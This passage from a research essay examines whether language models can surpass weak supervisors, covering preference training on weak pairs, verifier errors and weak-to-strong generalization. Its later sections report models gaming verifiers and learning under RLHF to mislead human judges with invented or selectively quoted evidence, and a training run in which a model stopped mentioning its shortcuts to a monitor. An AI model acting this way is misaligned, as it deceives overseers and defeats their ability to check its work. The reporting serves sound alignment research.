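
The training data contained no right answers, so the student surpassed its data in sense (c). But Llama could already solve 14% of the shortest-path problems, so the experiment shows only that it gave right answers more often. Accuracy per answer can't establish sense (d).

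There is no evidence for sense (a) or (b) either. The judge was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the student, and Yao and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on a task also rank its wrong answers better. GPT-4o probably recognised better answers partly because it knew something about the right ones. The answer key also helped, because it prevented any judge from marking down a right answer. A supervisor without a key would have to rank a mixture of right and wrong answers without knowing which were which.

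### Weak answers over weaker ones

Geng and colleagues call the idea behind their theorem for simple classifiers the delta learning hypothesis, and most of their evidence for it comes from language models.

The researchers began with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from many models, graded by GPT-4. They removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs, either to imitate the chosen answers or to prefer them to the rejected ones.

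In a stricter experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the chosen answers itself, and its smaller relative Llama-3.2-3B wrote the rejected ones. No chosen answer could then be better than what the student already gave. The scores are averages over eight standard tests:

| Student | Source of the pairs | Before | Imitating chosen answers | Preferring chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weak models, graded by GPT-4 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
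| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak models, graded by GPT-4 | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Both students got worse when trained to imitate the answers, but slightly better when trained to prefer them to weaker ones. In the stricter experiment, Geng and colleagues also reversed the pairs, training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers, and its score fell to 63.2. The comparison of rankings above lacked this control. The result suggests that the order of the answers matters, though the correct order raised the score by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The 1.1-point gap between the two orders is somewhat stronger evidence.

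The supervisor in the stricter experiment is a rule that the larger model's answer is better. The student scored slightly higher on average than an earlier version of itself, which had supplied its best training answers. This is a weak form of sense (c), because it compares average scores rather than single answers.

### From three headings to eighty-one

The formatting experiment gives a much larger effect. Geng and colleagues treated the number of bold section headings as the measure of quality and built about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of headings. Llama-3.2-3B started at an average of 5.9 headings per answer:

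| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to imitate the examples reduced its number of headings towards theirs. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number far above three, until the student was turning almost every word into a heading. Measured by number of headings, this is the clearest case of sense (c) in these experiments, since no training answer had more than three.

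As with path lengths, the pairs contained no information about when the student should stop adding headings. Formatting is an easy case because the student could already write headings and only had to write them more often. A model can't reach the right answer to a mathematics problem just by doing more of whatever makes one wrong answer rank above another.

### Matching a much stronger supervisor

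Geng and colleagues next tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1. For 271,000 prompts, Tülu's developers had collected answers, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o grade them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without grading any of them.

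The student's average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the weak pairs and to 63.0 with the original data. The 0.4-point difference means little, especially since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds for their own recipe, but the weak pairs clearly did about as well as the expensive original ones. The recipe also raised another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

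"Weak" needs some qualification. The 3B model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but it was much better at some tasks and much worse at others. Sorting the published scores by whether the chosen model was weaker than the student on each test gives a more modest picture:

| Chosen over rejected model | Student's average afterwards | Tests where the chosen model was weaker | Mean gain there | Tests where it was equal or stronger | Mean gain there |
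|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 9 | 1.7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 4 | 2.6 | 7 | 8.1 |

In the best run, about 85% of the total gain came from tests on which the chosen model was already better than the student. On MATH, the student rose from 31.2% to 42.6% with pairs from Qwen, but the chosen model scored 63.1%. The student may simply have learned from a stronger model's answers.

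The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are better evidence for the hypothesis. Training on Llama pairs raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 75.7%. That model was only 0.3 points weaker than the student, so the pairs from Qwen 1.5B are clearer evidence. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2%, almost ten points below the student's starting score, and the student still rose to 79.8%.

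Even here, the student did not learn from failures alone. A model that solves two thirds of such problems writes many right answers, and some may solve problems that the student gets wrong. The student surpassed its chosen model's average, which meets the weaker standard of transcendence, but it did not necessarily surpass the best answer it saw to each question. Only the pairs that Yao and colleagues built rule out the possibility that the student learned from right answers.

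### What the student already knew

A rule that always prefers the larger model's answer can't solve any problem, so surpassing it in sense (a) is trivial. Its verdicts still matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, the student averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the rule. As in the experiments of Yao and colleagues, a more capable judge brought no overall gain. It remains open whether the trained student could judge the pairs better than the rule, which would be surpassing it in sense (b).

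The pairs may have brought out abilities that the student's base model already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, scored 83.7% on GSM8K and 43.0% on MATH. The student scored 83.4% and 42.6% after tuning on Qwen pairs, and 84.2% and 42.6% after tuning on the original Tülu data. Three very different kinds of training led to nearly the same results, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. None of these experiments tests sense (d).

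The rule can also give the wrong ranking for a whole category of behaviour. Geng and colleagues tested how well the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The student's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7% after training on the best Qwen pairs, compared with 79.1% after training on the original data. The likely reason is that the rule ranks the larger Qwen model above the smaller one, although the larger model resists only 57.6% of jailbreak attempts and the smaller one resists 71.1%.

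### Why the strongest pairs did harm

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues trained the student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' grades grew, but the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student, using a better one added little.

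Two of the 21 pairings made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the strongest model, the 72B, and the rejected answers came from the 32B or the 14B model. During this training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

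*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. The DPO loss allows such a fall. It isn't limited to the training examples, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found it on test data.

This happens because answers share features. A word's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves this state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which also changes the scores of all other words.

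Suppose, as a simplification, that words differ only in how negative they are, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its state by 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words:

| | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Change in score | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Probability after | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

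The training has lowered the loss, because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But the answer that became more likely is "Yes", the opposite of the one the supervisor preferred.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained the small model OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more serious case, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

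The effect is stronger when the two answers are similar. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the internal vectors that the model computes along each answer. With *H*₊ as the sum for the chosen answer and *H*₋ as the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$H_+\cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2.$$

A pair with a high score is likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. Removing such pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen answers.

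This explanation fits the harm from the strongest Qwen models, since two large models from one family probably give similar answers to most prompts. Geng and colleagues did not test it, for example by removing the most similar pairs. The quality gap between such models may also have been too small for the trained model to learn much from.

Lowering the probability of both ranked answers isn't harmful in itself, because both are wrong. It helps if the lost probability goes to the correct answer, but it may go to another wrong one, and the ranking doesn't control which.

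### Adoption in Olmo 3

Developers soon used the method to train a large open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training includes a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), the Olmo 3 developers used pairs ranked by model size and pairs ranked by a language model, and found that the two kinds complemented each other. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the original pair as Qwen3-32B ranked over Qwen3-0.6B.

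The DPO stage mostly helped the reasoning version of the model:

| Test | 7B before DPO | 7B after | 32B before DPO | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

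Reinforcement learning also brought larger improvements when it followed DPO than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning. The developers had kept the large gap between the two models but no longer required both to be weak. These results show that contrasting a strong model with a weak one can be useful in practice, but not that a student can surpass its supervision. Qwen3-32B scores 90.2 on LiveCodeBench and 88.3 on ZebraLogic, well above both students even after DPO.

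*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference pairs of this kind can also pass on an unwanted tendency to agree with the user, even when the data are neutral.

### Learning to tell the two models apart

Curci and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefits of size-ranked pairs and mostly failed. They started with the preference data of OLMo-2-1B, in which a language model had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with new ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised the 1B student's average over four tests by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They also trained six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Half of these students got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less than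 with the original data.

Their explanation is that the student learns to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it better. Suppose the chosen model uses some stylistic feature, such as bold text, in a share *p*_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share *p*_r. Someone who looks only at this feature can then pick the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

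If the chosen model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, guessing the chosen answer from bold text alone is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same shortcut. With many models, the one that uses more bold text is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bold text becomes less informative.

The measurements are consistent with this account. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. For one pairing, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the two models' answers to GSM8K problems. Students trained on single pairs learned to predict the preferred answer much more accurately than students trained on the original data, yet they improved less on the tests. Curci and colleagues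 did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they have not shown that these differences caused the failure.

It is unclear why Geng and colleagues succeeded with OLMo-2-7B when Curci and colleagues failed with OLMo-2-1B. The students differed in size, the answers came from different models, and Geng and colleagues adjusted more training settings, including the amount of data. In their best Qwen pairs, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student was less likely to learn simply to write longer answers. The failure provides little evidence about whether models can learn from weak answers, because Curci and colleagues took the chosen answers from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, most of which were probably stronger than the students.

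Adding more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. The average gain rose from 0.55 points with single pairs to 1.45 with tiers for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. It did not rise for Mistral-7B. All of these gains were well below those from the original data. Model size no longer predicts quality across families, so Curci and colleagues assigned the tiers using scores on three benchmarks. This method needs no judge, but someone still has to know the correct answers to score the benchmarks.

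## Errors the supervisor cannot see

Training on rejections moves probability to whatever the supervisor lets through, so undetected errors limit how accurate the student can become.

### How many surviving answers are right

Suppose a student answers the same question many times. It gives a correct answer with probability *p* and an undetected error with probability *u*, and the supervisor rejects everything else. If training removes every rejected answer and keeps the others in proportion, the student's accuracy becomes

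$$\frac{p}{p+u}.$$

With *p* = 0.2, accuracy rises from 20% to 67% if *u* = 0.1, but only to 33% if *u* = 0.4. If the supervisor also wrongly rejects a share *r* of the correct answers, *p*(1 − *r*) replaces *p* in both places in the formula. Rejecting half of the correct answers lowers the two results to 50% and 20%, so in the second case the student is no better than when it started.

A student can still surpass its supervisor in sense (a). A supervisor that could answer 30% of such questions correctly would start out ahead of the student but fall behind it in both cases without wrong rejections. Sense (b) is harder to satisfy. With *u* = 0.1, the supervisor's verdicts are right for 90% of the untrained student's answers but only 67% of the trained student's, because training has removed the errors the supervisor could catch.

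More verdicts of the same kind don't help separate the correct answer from the undetected error, because the supervisor accepts both every time. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same limit, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. Without the penalty, training favours whichever accepted answer was already more likely. If the correct answer and the undetected error are each a single text, long training would on average take accuracy from 67% towards 100% when the correct answer starts out more likely, and from 33% towards zero when the error does.

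The student can learn about undetected errors only by generalising from detected ones. A student that often drops a minus sign may do so both in places the supervisor checks and in places it doesn't. Rejecting the errors in checked places can then reduce those in unchecked places too. If this halves *u* from 0.4 to 0.2, the limit rises from 33% to 50%. But the student can instead learn to keep the minus sign only in the places the supervisor checks.

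The limit applies to each question separately, so the overall result is worse than the averages suggest. Suppose an easy question has *p* = 0.9 and *u* = 0, and a hard one has *p* = 0.01 and *u* = 0.09. If the student tries each question once, 91% of the accepted answers are right. If it keeps trying until the supervisor accepts an answer, it gets the easy question right every time and the hard one 10% of the time, an average of 55%.

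Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They drew at least 200 programs per task from most models and kept those that passed the unit tests of HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of these programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

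Weaker models produced more undetected errors. For several of them, programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so more attempts could not have closed the gap. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, because the models soon solved the easy tasks and later acceptances came from hard ones. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. These experiments involved no training, but the same limit applies when developers train a student on its own accepted answers.

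### A supervisor with no undetected errors

Proof checkers come closest to *u* = 0. One is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but it can't search for proofs itself. It may reject a correct proof that takes too long to check, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that the student can then try again.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model based on Gemini first turned about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million formal statements by translating the same problems in different ways. AlphaProof then attempted these problems and learned from its own checked attempts. According to the lectures,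 this is why it outperformed earlier provers, which had learned from fixed collections of proofs.

A perfect checker doesn't help a student that never finds a correct proof. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof therefore generated variants of the problem and did further reinforcement learning on those variants alone. Some variants are easier, so the student can solve them and build the skills it needs for the original. Lean can also check individual steps, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses these checks in training. A verdict on a single step is much more informative to the student than a verdict on a hundred-step proof.

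AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and other provers soon overtook it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. A third system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. By April 2026, Aristotle and AxiomProver had each written formal solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

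These are the clearest cases of surpassing a supervisor in sense (a), though not in sense (b), because Lean's verdicts are already right. The provers also learned from sources other than Lean. Aristotle, for example, combines proof search with reasoning in ordinary language, a skill it could hardly have learned from Lean's verdicts alone.

Undetected errors can still arise when someone translates a problem into Lean. If the translation is wrong, the student may prove a different theorem from the one intended, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof because it is valid. This does little harm in training, because proving the wrong theorem is still good practice. It matters when people rely on the result, so a person who can't judge the proof must still be able to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

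### When judging is easier than answering

Most supervisors miss some errors, even if they judge answers better than they produce them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a "generation-verification gap" as higher accuracy from choosing among several of a model's answers than from taking a single one. It finds this gap on three test sets using majority voting, but voting doesn't require the model to judge any answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, the most common answer is right even if the model can't recognise a single error.

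*The Future of Facts* tests judgment directly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. They then asked each model to name the answer and, separately, to accept or reject a proposed one. The models consistently learned to judge before they learned to answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their judgment declined more slowly and levelled off well above it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with stock prices and basketball scores. When the facts were old and less written about, these models could often judge a proposed answer but not recall the correct one.

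A model could supervise questions that it can't answer if it can still reject wrong answers to them. How much better it is at rejecting than at answering depends on which wrong answers it has to reject. In the paper's example, "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. A student that learns from rejections will stop saying "Banana" first, so its remaining errors will be harder to judge than those in the original test.

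A model can even be better at answering than at judging. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models almost always gave the new answer, but as judges they accepted both the old and new answers. Such a model would answer correctly itself but still accept a student's outdated answer. The training had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world updates often omit this too.

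A supervisor's miss rate also changes with the student. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, describes one that judged answers without a stored solution and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 60%. Removing those wrong answers would raise the weak model's accuracy to 44%, but the strong model's only to 64%. If the verifier had still caught 68% of the errors, the strong model would have reached 82%. The verifier was also least useful on the hardest problems, where a student most needed help. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

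### Random misses and predictable ones

Misses do less damage if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a verifier that makes random errors and finds that the outcome of training depends on

$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

If *J* is positive, the student's accuracy approaches 100%, and the verifier's errors mainly slow the improvement. If *J* is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

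This is consistent with the limit of *p*/(*p* + *u*) because the two results assume different kinds of error. With *p* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.4, the supervisor misses half of all wrong answers. If a coin toss decides each time whether it catches an error, every wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.5 and the correct one earns 1, so *J* is 0.5 and training can find the correct answer. If the supervisor instead always misses the same half, those errors earn as much as the correct answer, and removing the rejected answers leaves the student 33% correct. A supervisor who misses half of the wrong answers and also rejects half of the correct ones at random has *J* = 0, so the student learns nothing.

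*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies errors that follow a pattern, such as a verifier accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword. A student that learns the keyword gets the full reward whether or not it solves the problem, so the reward no longer drives improvement. Training can collapse if the pattern is easy to learn and conflicts with solving the task. Wrong rejections that follow a pattern tend to be less serious, because the student can learn to phrase its correct answers differently. *Checking the Checkers* draws a similar distinction and adds that predictable errors the student can't cause either erode accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

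A verifier that does well in a test may do badly in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based verifiers for mathematics with language-model verifiers. The rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers, especially from stronger students. The language-model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but students learned to exploit them, so rewards rose without a matching improvement in mathematics. Verifiers that only output a verdict were harder to exploit than those that first wrote out their reasoning.

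### Training against human judgment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether students also learn to exploit the weaknesses of human judges. Getting every verdict from people would have cost too much, so they trained the models using stand-ins for human judgment and had people judge the models before and after training.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a network that imitated human ratings. They trained another model to write programs. People in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its task. This reward acts as a supervisor that can't write the program and rejects only some of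 the wrong ones.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, with ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the judges:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers that judges approved |
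|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges weren't simply facing harder tasks. With ratings for the specific task, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

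The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence to support wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Nobody had rewarded deception itself. A detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

These were small models from 2023, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. Correctness might also have risen if the models had started with more knowledge. But the result shows that *u* can grow during training even when the supervisor stays the same. The formula for removing rejected answers holds only if *p* and *u* keep their original ratio, so it overestimates the accuracy of a student that learns to produce undetected errors.

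A similar problem arises when the supervisor reads a student's reasoning as well as its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

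In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. A supervisor who relied only on the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### When students correct a weak supervisor

The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which a large model trains on a small model's labels, are a more hopeful comparison. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The student was trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels but didn't reproduce all of its mistakes.

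With two classes, the condition for this is simple. Let *e* be the supervisor's error rate, *d* the share of examples on which student and supervisor disagree, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Then

$$\text{student's error rate}=e-d\,(2q-1).$$

A student can surpass its supervisor only if it sometimes disagrees with the supervisor and is right in more than half of those disagreements. For instance, if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples, and the student disagrees with it on 20% of examples and is right in three quarters of those cases, the student is wrong on only 20% of examples.

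Charikar and colleagues (2024) developed a more general version, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le\text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon).$$

The misfit measures how far the student departs from the supervisor's labels, and ε allows for departures that don't bring it closer to the truth. In the example, the misfit is 20 points and ε is 10. Someone without the right answers can measure the misfit but not ε. The Bregman paper also objects that such bounds often assume the student's model family contains the correct answer and that they don't explain why a larger student is usually needed.

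Random errors keep ε small. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a random fifth of pneumonia patients as having bronchitis. Among patients who look alike, four in five labels still say pneumonia, so a student that can't predict the exceptions learns to diagnose pneumonia in all these patients. But if the supervisor makes this mistake for every patient over 80, the student can predict it from the patient's age. The student reproduces the mistake and agrees with the supervisor more closely than it did when the errors were random. A supervisor with 80% accuracy and random errors may therefore produce a better student than one with 90% accuracy and predictable errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

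Prior knowledge can keep a student model from learning some of its supervisor's predictable errors. Mallen and Belrose read the results of Burns and colleagues as evidence that large pretrained models tend towards correct answers. A student that can already recognize pneumonia fairly well may learn the correct rule more easily than the supervisor's rule, which adds an exception for age. This protection weakens as the number of labels with the same error grows.

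*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that rely on a misleading feature, such as which hospital took a scan. It notes that both the supervisor and the unlabelled examples often carry such biases, although most theory assumes clean data. It proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then again on the examples where the student is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This helps if the student is more confident when it is right, but a student that has fully absorbed the bias will be confident in its biased answers too.

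Students in these weak-to-strong experiments train on a fixed set of labelled examples. They can copy the supervisor's mistakes, but they can't search for new mistakes as a student in reinforcement learning can. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about a supervisor who rejects a student's own answers, particularly over a long training run.

### Reducing undetected errors

Using several supervisors can help if they miss different errors. Suppose three supervisors each miss half of a student's wrong answers and reject no correct ones. With *p* = 0.2, each alone would leave *u* = 0.4 and an accuracy of 33%. If their misses are independent, only an eighth of the wrong answers get past all three, so *u* falls to 0.1 and accuracy rises to 67%. If they all miss the same errors, accuracy stays at 33%. If their misses are independent but each also rejects a fifth of the correct answers, again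 independently, only about half of the correct answers get past all three, and accuracy is 51%.

Different people seem to miss many of the same errors. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth. If judges' errors were independent, two judges' verdicts should have a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49²). The measured correlation was 0.63, so the judges must have shared many of their mistakes. The two simple unit tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, which suggests that a program that checks code the way people do would add little. Useful variety has to come from supervisors who check different things. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends combining rules with a language model, but mainly to avoid rejecting correct answers.

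Another remedy is to obtain a few ordinary labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this by pricing a correct label at one dollar and a weak label, from a small language model, at ten cents. They trained Llama-3-8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks with two classes:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
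|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A mixture of weak and correct labels worked best at middling budgets, while buying only correct labels worked best at large ones. A capable student may need very few correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 10 to 16 correct examples, while the weak labels for the same test were 70% accurate. The examples mostly showed the model what the task was, since so few could not have taught it the contents of MMLU. For a task that nobody can solve, even ten correct labels may be unavailable.

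Correct labels can also reveal undetected errors before they spread. If a third of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of eight has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the same chance requires about 300 labels. Each stage of training requires a new sample because the student's errors change, and whoever labels it must be able to spot errors that the supervisor missed.

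The aim of early stopping is to end training after the student has learned the general pattern in the labels but before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists this as one of three common theoretical explanations for why students surpass weak supervisors. The other two are that the student can represent more than the supervisor and that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily. The paper studies students trained to convergence with none of these advantages and finds that the number of examples the supervisor labels plays a role, so early stopping may not always be necessary.

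It is hard to know when to stop training. Mallen and Belrose stopped each stage when performance on held-out labels no longer improved, but in the first stage those labels came from the same weak supervisor. Such labels can show when a student starts memorising random errors, but not when it starts copying predictable ones, because copying those improves its score. Reward is no better a guide in reinforcement learning, as the rising approval in Wen and colleagues' study illustrates. A ranking that doesn't determine when to stop has the same weakness.

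Mallen and Belrose also tested a loss from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. Burns and colleagues had found that this loss helped, but Mallen and Belrose found that it made little difference, which they say fits the earlier results for smaller models. The student's confidence is worth trusting over the supervisor's labels only if the student knows more than the supervisor.
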